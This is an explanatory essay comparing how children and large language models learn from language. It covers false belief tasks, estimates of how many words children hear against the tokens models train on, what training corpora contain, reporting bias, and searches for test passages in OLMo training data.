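# How the training data of humans and language models differ, and what each learns from social exchange

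## What is being compared, and why does it matter for the study of social understanding?

Children and large language models both learn from language, and both come to answer questions about what other people think. A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to predict text. A child hears comparatively little speech, much of it in conversations the child takes part in, while a model trains on an enormous amount of writing, most of which strangers produced for other readers. Psychologists and computer scientists compare the two, hoping to learn how much of human social understanding comes from language itself and whether models miss something by learning without social interaction.

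Much of this research uses short stories like this one. David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David stores it in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out again for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to chill it. David comes home and wants to put the wine out. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, "David thinks the wine is in the". The right completion is "garage", because David doesn't know that Marta moved the wine. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave this story and others like it to 41 language models and compared the results with adults' answers to the same stories.

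The adults typed a word. For a model, researchers usually read off the probabilities it assigns to the two candidate words. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, scored the wine story by the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{garage})}{p(\text{fridge})}$$

A positive value is counted as the answer "garage". For example, if a model gave "garage" a probability of 0.4 and "fridge" 0.1, the log-odds would be 2.

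A single answer of "garage" shows very little. A reader might pick it because the garage comes first in the story, or because "thinks" often introduces a mistake. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses 12 such stories in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. In half of them the main character watches the move, so the right answer is the new location. The versions also differ in which location comes first, which comes last, and whether the final sentence has the character "think" something or simply go to get the object. Someone who always chose the first location, or always the last, would score 50%. The 613 adults whose answers the researchers kept scored about 83%, so a model should not be held to a perfect score. A score well above 50% across the whole set shows that the answers depend on whether the character saw the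 move, but it does not show whether any idea of what the character believes is involved.

### The false belief task

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) traces the research to a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, restate a difficulty that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others pointed out. If David thinks his wine is in the garage and it is there, anyone who knows where it is can predict where he will look without considering what he believes. The state of the world and a person's belief about it lead to different predictions only when the belief is false. Researchers therefore use the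 false belief task, which asks where a character will look for an object that someone has moved, in some versions without the character's knowledge.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built the version for children in 1983. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells their story. A boy named Maxi knows that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard, but while he is at the playground, his mother moves it to the green one. Children are then asked where Maxi will look. Wimmer and Perner told each child two such stories and counted a child as passing only if both answers were right. Their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, reports that none of the 3–4-year-olds passed, against 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Forgetting explains few of the failures, since 4–6-year-olds who answered wrongly had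 forgotten the object's first location in only about 20% of cases.

Later studies mostly agree about the direction of change but put it somewhat earlier. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies. At 30 months, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and each further year multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.94, which gives about 75% at 56 months. The 1983 figures look lower probably in part because children had to get both answers right. Nearly all the pooled studies offered two possible answers, so guessing would give the right one half the time. Children under about three and a half did reliably worse than that because they said the character would look where the object really was, rather than guessing.

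According to Bloom and German, a child can fail the false belief task and still have a good deal of theory of mind. To pass, a child has to follow two characters through a story, remember both locations and understand that the question is where Maxi *will* look, not where he should. Three-year-olds also fail a task with no beliefs in it, in which someone photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows. Yet children too young to pass the false belief task already adjust to what others know. In a 1996 experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and gesture towards it if their parent had been absent when it was put there.

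Bloom and German did regard success as informative, but that is now disputed too. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes a simpler rule that would produce the right answers: people who saw what happened will get it right, and people who didn't will get it wrong. With two boxes, the only wrong one is where Maxi left his chocolate, so a child using this rule gives the correct answer. Researchers can distinguish this rule from an understanding of belief by adding a third box. Medical Xpress (2021) reported on experiments that added a red box that never held the chocolate. Young children split evenly between it and the box where Maxi had put the chocolate. A child who understood what Maxi believed would have no reason to choose the red box.

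The reply from defenders of the usual interpretation concerns a different puzzle. Children who have begun to pass the false belief task often begin to fail the easy version, in which the character sees everything. The psychologist William Fabricius thinks children of this age use rules about seeing and have no concept of belief until they are six or seven. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to Fabricius, argues that they do understand belief but are confused because the question is so trivial.

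The same dispute applies to language models. The wine story has two locations, and the rule about seeing stated above gives the right answer whether or not David watches, so a model could score perfectly on all 192 passages by following that rule. In 2022, Trott and colleagues distinguished three ways to interpret a model's success. On the "duck test" view, any evidence that persuades us that infants or apes represent beliefs should also persuade us that a model does. "Axiomatic rejection" holds that a program without a body or a social life cannot reason about minds, so its success shows that the test is flawed. The third position, "differential construct validity", holds that the test is valid for people but not for models, because the two may reach the same answer by different processes. Trott and colleagues endorse none of these positions, and think that success across a wide range of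 experiments would be the best evidence available.

### Two learners

A child learns language from people nearby. Some of what the child hears is child-directed speech, which is usually simpler and more repetitive than talk between adults. Some is overheard speech, which the speaker addresses to someone else. The child also answers, asks, points and protests, and other people respond. This is social exchange, in which what each party says or does depends on what the other just said or did. If a toddler asks for "that" and her father hands her the wrong toy, she learns that he did not know which one she meant, and she can try again.

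A language model starts from text that software has cut into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the training program checks the token that the writer actually used, and the program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its predictions) so that this token would have received a higher probability. Formally, training reduces the average of

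$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The same step repeats over the whole collection of text. What the model can pick up in this way are language statistics, the patterns of which words occur with which others. These can be subtle, and they may include what writers tend to put after a character has left the room. But nothing the model predicts has any effect on the text. The writer finished long ago.

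Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, preferences or rewards. Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe how OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data, is trained with all three. The models first imitate example answers, then learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and finally receive rewards for answers that a program can check.

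Post-training makes it harder to call a model a text-only learner. Trott and colleagues excluded models trained on human feedback from their 2022 analysis because the training signal for such models arguably goes beyond language statistics. A later section discusses whether this feedback counts as social exchange in the sense just given.

### Two directions of inference

Researchers use this comparison to draw conclusions about both people and models. One argument about people is that, since a model trained only on text passes tests of reasoning about beliefs, children could learn such reasoning from language. This bears on an old disagreement about whether people are born with this ability or acquire it. Some researchers who think it is acquired give language a large role. Children hear verbs such as "know" and "believe", and sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies",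 which can be true even if Fred did not go. No study of children can isolate the effect of language, since every child also has a body, companions and an evolved brain. A pretrained model has none of these, and nobody designed it to have a notion of a person with beliefs.

Trott and colleagues made a two-step argument in 2022. First, if a model's predictions shift with what a character knows, then language statistics are enough, in principle, to produce that much sensitivity, which weakens the claim that it requires innate equipment or social experience. Second, the model can serve as a distributional baseline, where its word probabilities estimate how much of a human response could come from language statistics. The researchers predict people's answers from the model's log-odds, then check whether adding the character's knowledge improves the prediction. If it does, people are drawing on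 something that this model lacks. Even a model that matched people completely might get its answers in another way, because it was trained on far more language than any child hears.

The other inference runs from people to models, and holds that because children need conversation, models do too. The premise has some support. According to OECS, deaf children of hearing parents, who miss much of the talk around them about what people think and want, often don't reach until adolescence the milestones that hearing children reach before school. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested a hypothesis about post-training that rests on a similar argument. Human communication rewards people who coordinate with a partner's perspective and punishes those who fail to. Post-training likewise rewards answers that serve the user's intent, so it might improve a model's performance on tasks about other minds. This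 argument assumes that the reward does for a model something like what conversation does for a child, and that assumption needs evidence.

The first inference is about what suffices and the second is about what is necessary, so a single result can bear on both. A model that had learned from text alone and reasoned robustly about beliefs would support the first and be a counterexample to the second. How one interprets a correct answer about David's wine therefore affects both inferences.

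### Why children need less language

Language models train on far more words than a person encounters in a lifetime. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts this difference, called the data gap, at around 1,000 to 100,000 times, depending on the model and the person. Frank lists three possible explanations for how children learn from so many fewer words, and says more than one may be true.

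The first candidate is prior knowledge. Because evolution shaped the human brain, infants may start out with some grasp of objects, agents and events, or with a brain organised to acquire one quickly. Such a child would not have to work out from language that David can have beliefs. The second candidate is sensory grounding. Children see, touch and taste what people talk about, and they have searched for things that were no longer where they left them. A model has to reconstruct all this from descriptions. Frank's last candidate is interactive input. Adults often simplify what they say to children, and children take part in the conversations they learn from. As indirect evidence, Frank cited training on human feedback, which he called "interaction training" and thought was probably responsible for how well ChatGPT responds in conversation. This evidence is suggestive at best, because such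 training rewards appropriate replies, which need not reflect more efficient learning.

Later work has treated this list as hypotheses to test. Rivière and colleagues followed models through training to see whether exposure to language is enough for reasoning about beliefs. In 2026, Trott and colleagues still considered grounding, social interaction and innate constraints possible explanations for why people learn more from less language. They proposed building each one into the training or design of models to see what changes.

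Frank also warned that in all such tests, part of the apparent gap may come from how researchers test each learner. Models often face complex reasoning problems, while children get simple tasks with a great deal of support. The false belief task also differs between the two. A child typically watches dolls or hears a story from an adult, who also checks that the child remembers where the object was, and many studies exclude children who don't. A model receives a written passage, and its score may be calculated from two probabilities without the model producing an answer. Frank called for tests that give both the same problem, and pointed to early attempts in word learning and infant social cognition. He still expected some of the gap to remain, because human adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having encountered far less language.

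## How much language does each receive?

Nobody has recorded every word a person hears between birth and adulthood, so researchers estimate the total from samples. Frank's 2023 article uses rates of roughly a million words a month for children who hear a lot of talk and about 100,000 for children who hear very little. At those rates, a person would hear 6 million to 60 million words by the age of five and 24 million to 240 million by the age of 20.

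Reading adds a good deal to this. Frank imagines someone who reads two or three books of about 100,000 words a week for 10 to 15 years. That is a little over 10 million words a year, or roughly 150 million by the age of 20. It raises the upper estimate for a literate 20-year-old to around 400 million words, though people who read constantly will have encountered more.

### How researchers count what children hear

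Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, sets out the steps behind a monthly rate. They begin with 42 children from two earlier studies, whose researchers transcribed recordings by hand. Adults addressed an average of 1,537 words an hour to these children. Frank assumed that a child is awake for 12 hours a day, or about 365 hours a month, which gives

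$$1{,}537 \times 365 \approx 561{,}000 \text{ words a month}$$

At that rate, a child has heard about 34 million words by the age of five, near the middle of the earlier range. But children differ a lot. One standard deviation above or below the average corresponds to multiplying or dividing it by 1.71, so about two-thirds of five-year-olds would have heard between 20 million and 58 million words.

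The calculation assumes that adults talk as much during untranscribed hours as during transcribed ones. If families talk more when a researcher is present, the estimate is too high. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same as the child grows. Frank checked this against four other sets of recordings and found no clear change between 8 and 36 months, but there is less support for extending the rate to age five or beyond. The count leaves out overheard speech, so the total number of words within earshot must be higher.

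When researchers record whole days, they don't have to guess about the unrecorded hours. Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, pooled more than 40,000 hours of such recordings from 12 countries. Children aged 2 to 48 months wore a small recorder for the day, and software estimated who was speaking and counted the adult vocalizations that were near and clear. One vocalization can contain several words, so these counts do not convert directly into words a month. Current software also cannot reliably separate speech addressed to the child from speech the child overhears.

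In this large sample, Bergelson and colleagues found no significant link between a mother's education, which they used to measure social class, and how much adults talked around her child or how much the child vocalized. The mothers' education ranged from no formal schooling to advanced degrees. The result was the same in the North American recordings alone. It doesn't support the common view that poorer parents talk less to their children and that this slows the children's language.

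This does not rule out a small association, and Bergelson and colleagues think there probably is one. Their best estimate, which draws on two earlier meta-analyses, is a correlation of about 0.1 between social class and the total amount of talk, which would account for only about 1% of the variation between children. One of the meta-analyses found a larger correlation, 0.34, for speech addressed to infants. Social class may therefore matter more for how much adults say to a child than for how much talk there is around the child.

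Children produced 27 more vocalizations an hour for every 100 extra adult vocalizations. The recordings cannot show whether the adults' talk caused this, talkative children draw more speech out of adults, or something else, such as shared genes, explains both.

### How much text models train on

Developers can count a model's training tokens exactly, but many don't publish the number. Even reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tend to be incomplete. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) found that only one of 40 randomly sampled reports on such models disclosed the data mixture, the number of tokens and the amount of computation. The figures below therefore come from developers who published them, and the strongest commercial models may have used more tokens.

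GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 500 billion tokens of training text, according to Frank's 2023 article. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, used about 15 trillion, a figure repeated by Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. Reports from 2026 cover a wide range:

- *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.1 trillion tokens for the main stage of pretraining.
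- *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion.
- Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, trained their model, Soofi S, on about 27 trillion.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 32 trillion for the smaller of two models and 33 trillion for the larger, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro thus trained on about 66 times as much text as GPT-3. Children's input has presumably changed very little in those six years, so developers' recent decisions account for that factor of 66 in the present gap between children and models.

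To compare these figures with a child's, we need to convert tokens to words, and the ratio varies. The transcripts of children's conversations that Frank used to train models in 2026 contain 24 million words, or about 47 million tokens, which is roughly two tokens per word. Ordinary English prose usually needs fewer, perhaps four tokens for every three words. The ratio also depends on how the software splits the text. Motif 3's developers let a single token span several words, and they estimate that the text they count as 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other schemes they compared. These differences hardly matter here, because the gap between children and models spans several powers of ten.

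Each entry in the table shows how many words the model trained on for every word the person has encountered. The table uses two tokens per word, which if anything understates the gap. The figure of 100 million words for a 13-year-old comes from Trhlik and colleagues, who took it from earlier research. It fits well with Frank's rate of 561,000 words a month, which would give about 88 million words from speech alone by age 13.

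| Person | Words met | GPT-3 (250 billion words) | Llama 3 (7.5 trillion words) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (16.5 trillion words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little talk | 6 million | 42,000 | 1,250,000 | 2,750,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 4,200 | 125,000 | 275,000 |
| 13-year-old | 100 million | 2,500 | 75,000 | 165,000 |
| Literate 20-year-old, upper estimate | 400 million | 600 | 19,000 | 41,000 |

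The ratios run from about 600 to almost 3 million, so a statement about the data gap needs to specify which person and which model it compares. Otherwise it can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Trhlik and colleagues, for instance, say that children encounter three to four orders of magnitude less language than models do, but the figures they give, 15 trillion tokens for models and 100 million words for children, differ by about five orders of magnitude. A child who hears 561,000 words a month would need almost 2.5 million years to hear as many words as DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on.

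### Repeated text, code and conversation

Some of a model's training tokens are repeats, which Droste and colleagues documented unusually well for their model. They gathered about 16.35 trillion tokens of text for the first phase of training. They scheduled the better sources for several passes, including more than eight for one collection of German web pages, which raised the pool to about 23 trillion tokens. The model trained on about 20 trillion of these, so counting each text once would lower the figure for this phase by roughly 20 to 30%. Distinct texts also sometimes overlap in content, because the pool included machine translations and rephrased versions of existing pages.

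I would not deduct the repeats, though, at least when the comparison is with a child.

 Word counts for children include repetition too: a picture book read aloud thirty times counts thirty times.

Repetition matters far more for child-scale models, which train on roughly as many words as a child hears. In 2026 Frank trained small models on the 24 million words of transcripts for 20 passes, so each model processed about 480 million words, more than the upper estimate for a literate 20-year-old. Trhlik and colleagues mention a model that went through its training text 1,500 times, which would come to 150 billion words for a collection of 100 million. Such a model is limited to the vocabulary and subject matter of a small collection, but it goes through that text far more times than any child could.

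A good deal of the training text isn't ordinary language. In the first phase of training for Soofi S, code and mathematics made up about a fifth of the mixture, and material meant to teach reasoning made up another tenth. If the same proportions held for Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion tokens, the smallest of the 2026 figures above, removing this material and the repeats would leave about 1.7 trillion words. That is still more than 4,000 times the upper estimate for a literate 20-year-old.

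Counting only conversation changes the comparison more, though how much depends on what counts as conversation. Training collections contain interviews, film scripts and forum threads, but developers rarely report how much. Counting these, models almost certainly still receive more conversation than children do. If just two words in every million that DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on came from conversations, it would have trained on about as many conversational words as adults address to a child by the age of five.

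The result reverses if we count only exchanges that the learner takes part in. A model takes part in none during pretraining, because its predictions don't affect the text. A child takes part in some, though they total well below 34 million words, since adults say plenty to children that gets no response. The next section covers how much of a child's input is addressed to the child and what it is about.

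### Do the senses count as data?

A more radical objection is that words are the wrong thing to count. Children also see, hear, touch, taste and smell all day, so on this view they are not short of data.

The argument is easiest to assess by converting both sides into bits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chooses among about 128,000 possible tokens, so each token takes at most 17 bits to record, and 33 trillion of them take about 560 trillion bits. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 79 million seconds by the age of five. Dividing one by the other gives

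$$\frac{33 \times 10^{12} \times 17}{79 \times 10^{6}} \approx 7 \text{ million bits per second}$$

If a child's senses deliver more than this, the five-year-old has received more raw data than the model.

Transcribed as text, the speech that adults address to a child amounts to only about 15 bits per second. Uncompressed video of modest quality, at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second in full colour, takes about 220 million bits per second. Measured as uncompressed video, what a child sees gives it about 30 times as much data as the model receives.

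But ordinary compression can reduce such a video to one or two million bits per second with little visible loss, because each frame looks much like the one before. The model's total is then larger again. Text also compresses well, since a reader or a model can often guess the next word, so the model's total would shrink too. The comparison therefore depends on how much of each stream is new information that the learner can use, and nobody has a settled way to measure this for a child. Still, the calculation shows that a child's total experience is not obviously smaller than a model's training data.

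Models increasingly receive images as well. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes mixing visual tokens with text from early in pretraining. If a child's sight counts as data, these images should count too, although a collection of images is very different from seeing the same kitchen for five years while people talk about what is in it.

The usual reply is that sensory data is not language. Someone could watch people move bottles around for years without learning that English speakers call one of the places a "fridge". The word has to come from other people, and the table shows how few words children need. On this view, sensory data does not narrow the data gap but may explain it. Hearing the word "fridge" once while seeing the fridge may teach as much as many uses in print. Frank makes a related point that children learn much less from some uses of a word than from others, for example when nothing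 in view helps them work out its meaning.

Children born blind generally learn to talk from an ordinary amount of speech, even though vision supplies most of the bits in the calculation above. This is partial evidence against the idea that children need little language because they receive so much sensory data. Deaf children whose parents sign with them from birth learn a sign language on much the same timetable as hearing children learn speech. No single sense, then, seems necessary for learning a language from so little exposure to it.

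This evidence does not show that children could manage without any sensory experience. A blind child can hold a cold bottle while someone talks about it, and a small amount of such well-timed experience might teach most of what other children learn through vision. Deaf children with hearing parents see as much as other children, but they make late progress on tests about other minds, which suggests that vision does not make up for the conversation they miss.

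## What is the language about, and to whom is it addressed?

The most common word in speech to young American children is "you". Montag, Jones and Smith (2018), in *Quantity and Diversity*, counted about 6.5 million words addressed to children under five in 4,432 recorded conversations. "You" occurred about 309,000 times, ahead of "is" and "the". At the average rate given earlier, 561,000 words a month, a child would hear "you" nearly 900 times a day, usually referring to the child. A language model also processes "you" many times in pretraining, but the writer was addressing someone else.

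### What children hear

Speech to young children is mostly about what is happening around them, such as the food on the table, the shoes that need to go on or the dog at the door. The sentences are short, and adults often say the same thing several times in slightly different ways. They also point, look at what they are talking about and change their tone of voice. By 16 months, children can follow a speaker's gaze to work out which object a new word names. Transcripts leave out the pointing, gaze and tone, so even a model trained on children's own conversations is trained on only part of what the children received.

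The vocabulary is very repetitive. In the transcripts that Montag and colleagues used, 1% of the distinct words account for 82% of the words spoken. "Bridge", the thousandth most common word, occurs 443 times and "snowboard" only once. If every family talked about the same things, an average child would hear "bridge" about once a day and "snowboard" about once a year.

Families don't all talk about the same things. To measure how much this matters, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained small models on transcripts of recordings made in the homes of 16 children, using 100,000 words from one home at a time. They then tested how well each model predicted further speech from the same home and from the others. For all 16 children, models did better on their own home, by an average of 0.77 bits per word, which means they gave each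 word about 1.7 times as much probability.

About 95% of this advantage came from words that were not in the model's training data, though these made up only 6% of the words in the test. A model did worse on speech from another child's home mainly because people there used more of these words. Some were probably names of people and pets or a family's own words for things, but others may have been transcription errors. The models differed little on tests of grammar. Six to twelve months after the training recordings, a model still predicted speech from the home it was trained on better, by about 0.46 bits per word. One child's language is thus a very local sample, from a few people the child meets every day for years.

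The amount of speech addressed to children also varies, with estimates cited by Montag and colleagues ranging from 2,000 to 50,000 words a day. Cultures differ in what adults use this speech for. Taumoepeau (2025), in *Pragmatics and Theory of Mind across cultures*, reviews a comparison of Dutch and Mozambican families in which the Dutch adults more often named things or asked about them, while the Mozambican adults more often told children what to do. Among Pacific families in New Zealand, those who identified more with European culture used more words for thinking and knowing. These patterns fit what each group wants for its children. Parents who value independence ask for a child's opinion, while those who put more weight on duties to others talk about behaviour and rules.

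### How often children hear about thoughts and wishes

*Hope for Syntactic Bootstrapping* (Harrigan, Hacquard and Lidz, 2019) reports how often words for mental states occur in CHILDES, the database of children's conversations from which Montag and colleagues drew their transcripts. Every million utterances contain 22,012 uses of "want", 10,187 of "think" and 364 of "hope". If an utterance averages four words, a child who hears 34 million words by the age of five will have heard "want" about 185,000 times, "think" about 86,000 times and "hope" about 3,000 times. Adults also say "know" a lot, often in questions such as "Do you know where your shoes are?"

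These totals overstate how much children hear about minds. An adult who says "I think it's time for bed" is telling the child to go to bed, and the adult's state of mind hardly matters. Harrigan and colleagues argue that children get used to this and take "Dora thinks that Swiper is behind the toy box" as a claim about where Swiper is. If he is behind the curtain, children say the sentence is wrong, even though Dora does think he is behind the toy box. This would explain some of the mistakes that psychologists usually attribute to children lacking a concept of belief.

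An experiment by Shevaun Lewis and two of the same researchers supports this explanation. They asked three-year-olds about the sentence "Dora thinks that Swiper is behind the curtain" in the same situation, and the children rejected it. Children who could not imagine a false belief should have accepted it, because Swiper was behind the curtain and they would have assumed that Dora thought so.

Thinking and wanting can't be seen, and they usually occur together, so watching Dora does little to show which of the two a new verb describes. Grammar provides a clue, because English speakers say that someone "thinks that it's a heart" but "wants it to be a heart". Harrigan and colleagues tested whether four-year-olds use this clue with "hope", a verb that fits both patterns and that children rarely hear. In their game, a puppet called Froggy won a sticker for every heart, but saw only one coloured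 point of each shape before guessing what it was. Most red shapes were hearts, so when he saw a red point he both wanted and expected a heart.

When the red shape turned out to be a star, children tended to reject "Froggy hopes that it's a heart", just as they did with "thinks". They accepted "Froggy hopes to get a heart", as they did with "wants". The grammar of the sentence affected which kind of mental state they took the verb to describe. Written text contains this clue too, so a language model gets it in far more examples than any child hears.

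Children can probably learn about minds without hearing many mental-state words. Taumoepeau describes a study in which differences in parents' talk about mental states statistically accounted for a difference between New Zealand and Iranian children on false belief tasks. But in research with Chinese children, better understanding of false beliefs was correlated with explanations and comparisons of people's behaviour rather than with talk about mental states. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest that counting words like "think" and "know" can miss some of the speech that teaches children about other people.

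### What models read

The Allen Institute for AI has documented the training data of its OLMo series of models unusually well. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), web pages made up 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the pretraining collection. Academic documents made up 13.6%, computer code 6.9% and web pages about mathematics 2.6%. Most of the remainder was scientific preprints. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up only 0.04%, but that is still about 2.5 billion tokens, or more than 30 times as many words as adults say to an average child by age five.

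Books, forums and synthetic text have no categories of their own in this collection, though earlier versions separated some of them. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the collection made for the first OLMo models, puts books at 0.2%, all from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old, out-of-copyright books. *OLMo* (2024) lists 80 billion tokens from the discussion site Reddit and 2,180 billion from web pages. Some developers also add synthetic text, such as the machine translations and reworded pages in the data for Soofi S.

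The category "web pages" covers both shop listings and short stories, so it is too broad to show what the text is about. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) therefore sorted a cleaned web collection of 200 billion tokens into 24 kinds of page. They had a large language model label a sample, trained a much smaller model to imitate its labels, and ran the smaller model on the whole collection. The two models agreed on about 92% of the pages where the large model was confident.

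Developers usually filter web text for quality before training. Wettig and colleagues also calculated what two common filters would keep. FineWeb-Edu favours pages with educational value, while the DCLM filter favours pages that resemble a set of reference texts, mostly conversations with the chatbot GPT-4.

| Kind of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
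| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Stories, novel chapters, poems and lyrics | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |

The first three rows add up to a rough share for conversation of 11.6% before filtering, 7.3% after FineWeb-Edu and 20.1% after DCLM. The share is nearly three times as high with DCLM as with FineWeb-Edu. These totals include some text that isn't conversation, because lectures and speeches count as transcripts. They also leave out some conversation, because each page gets only one label, so the dialogue in a novel counts as fiction.

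These shares let us estimate how much conversation one model was trained on. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that over 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining text came from a collection of web text that had already passed the DCLM filter. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the smaller versions trained on 4 trillion tokens and the largest on 6 trillion, or about one and a half passes through the collection. If the proportions in the table hold for OLMo 2, a smaller version would have trained on about 380 billion words of conversation, more than 11,000 times what adults say to an average child in five years. It would also have trained on about 100 billion words of fiction and verse, as much text as a million novels.

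The people in these conversations were talking to each other, so for the model, a forum thread most resembles overheard speech. But a child who overhears an argument in the kitchen usually knows the people and can see what they are arguing about. The next section discusses what children gain from overheard speech.

### Minds described and minds inferred

Writers often state what people think, want or fear. A narrator can write that David still believed the wine was in the garage, while a child at the party who sees him walk there has to work out why. This happens outside fiction too. In personal blogs, the largest category in Wettig and colleagues' collection, people describe their own experiences and opinions.

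This gives a model an enormous number of examples in which a description of someone's thoughts appears next to a description of what they did. Even if "think" made up only one in every 10,000 words of OLMo 2's training text, well below its usual rate in English, a smaller version of the model would still have encountered the word about 200 million times, compared with about 86,000 for a five-year-old.

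In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) point out that a text usually follows one main character, so readers learn more about that person's thoughts than about anyone else's. They suggest this may explain why GPT-3, a model now long out of date, answered questions about the main person in a situation more accurately than questions about others, by 5 to 15 percentage points. They also suggest that the model may have lost track of whom the pronouns referred to.

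The difference between models and children is one of degree. Parents name mental states aloud and read children stories in which a narrator does the same. Taumoepeau cites the argument, from research on picture books, that reading together exposes a child to the characters' points of view, the parent's and the child's own. The child can also ask why a character did something. When nobody explains why a person acted, the child still has the person's face and the rest of the scene to go on. A model reading a sentence about a man walking to a garage has only the surrounding text.

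### What writers leave out

Writers tend to leave out what they expect readers to know. As a result, how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens, a problem researchers call reporting bias. Few people write that bananas are yellow, or that someone who has left a room can't see what goes on in it. Sap and colleagues trace this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. They argue that the habit probably limits how much social common sense a model can learn from text.

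Speech to children leaves out at least as much. "Put that back over there" makes sense only to someone who can see the object and the shelf, while a writer who addresses strangers has to describe the setting. But the child can see what the speaker left out, whereas a model can learn what a writer left out only if other writers mentioned it elsewhere. Such mentions are often enough for simple facts, because trillions of words of training text probably include many explicit statements of things that almost nobody bothers to say, for instance in children's encyclopedias and language textbooks.

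Reporting bias may have a more lasting effect on which beliefs appear in text. Most everyday beliefs are true, and people rarely remark on them. Stories are more often about misunderstandings and lies than about a man who looks for his wine where it is. False beliefs therefore probably make up a larger share of the beliefs described in text than of those people hold in daily life. A model that learned this proportion might expect a character to be wrong whenever a passage mentions what the character thinks. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the verb "think" has such an effect on models' answers, and a later section examines their evidence.

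Sap and colleagues add that text doesn't show how words affect the person who receives them. In conversation, a speaker who sees a puzzled look can try again, but an encyclopedia article stays the same whether or not the reader follows it. They were describing what they call "static" text, such as news, books and Wikipedia. The description fits forum threads less well, because people there misread each other, object and explain again. Forums and comment sections make up a substantial part of web text. A model can learn from them how misunderstandings between other people usually go, but during pretraining it cannot cause a misunderstanding itself and see what happens.

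### Psychology's tests in the training data

Training data also includes descriptions of the tests that researchers later give to models. In the best-known version of the false belief task, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced in 1985, two dolls called Sally and Anne take the place of Maxi and his mother. Textbooks and websites have retold it ever since, generally with the right answer and an explanation of why young children get it wrong. The OLMo models train on academic papers and on Wikipedia, which has an article about the test.

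Three-year-olds have read none of this. They may know stories that depend on a false belief, such as "Little Red Riding Hood", in which the girl mistakes the wolf for her grandmother. But these stories don't include the experimenter's question and its answer.

A model could also have trained on the exact test passages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 for the 192 passages described earlier, which include the wine story. They excluded sources that seemed very unlikely to contain the passages, such as Wikipedia, code and academic papers. Both models' web text comes from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, so the researchers searched its index for the known addresses of the online archive that holds the passages. They found seven entries, but none contained the passages, because the archive displays its files with a script that the crawler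 did not run.

They searched the post-training data directly, again excluding sources that seemed unlikely to contain the passages. That left 437,000 examples for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3. They looked for word-for-word copies of the stories and of several questions that go with them, and found none.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues say they are certain that OLMo 2 never trained on the passages. Their certainty is justified for exact copies in the post-training examples they searched. Their check of the web pages was much narrower. It covered only known addresses, so it would have missed a copy on another site. They also did not search the sources they had set aside. Large-scale memorisation still seems unlikely, because models that had memorised the correct answers would not do badly on some versions of the stories, as these do.

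Familiarity with this kind of story is harder to rule out. Kouwenhoven and colleagues do not report searching for Sally and Anne or for discussions of the test, and they acknowledge that their passages follow much the same format. The passages' design offers some protection, since a model that had learned only to choose the place where the character left the object would score 50%. But a model could also have learned the rule about seeing, described earlier, from explanations of the test, and that rule gives the right answer to every passage.

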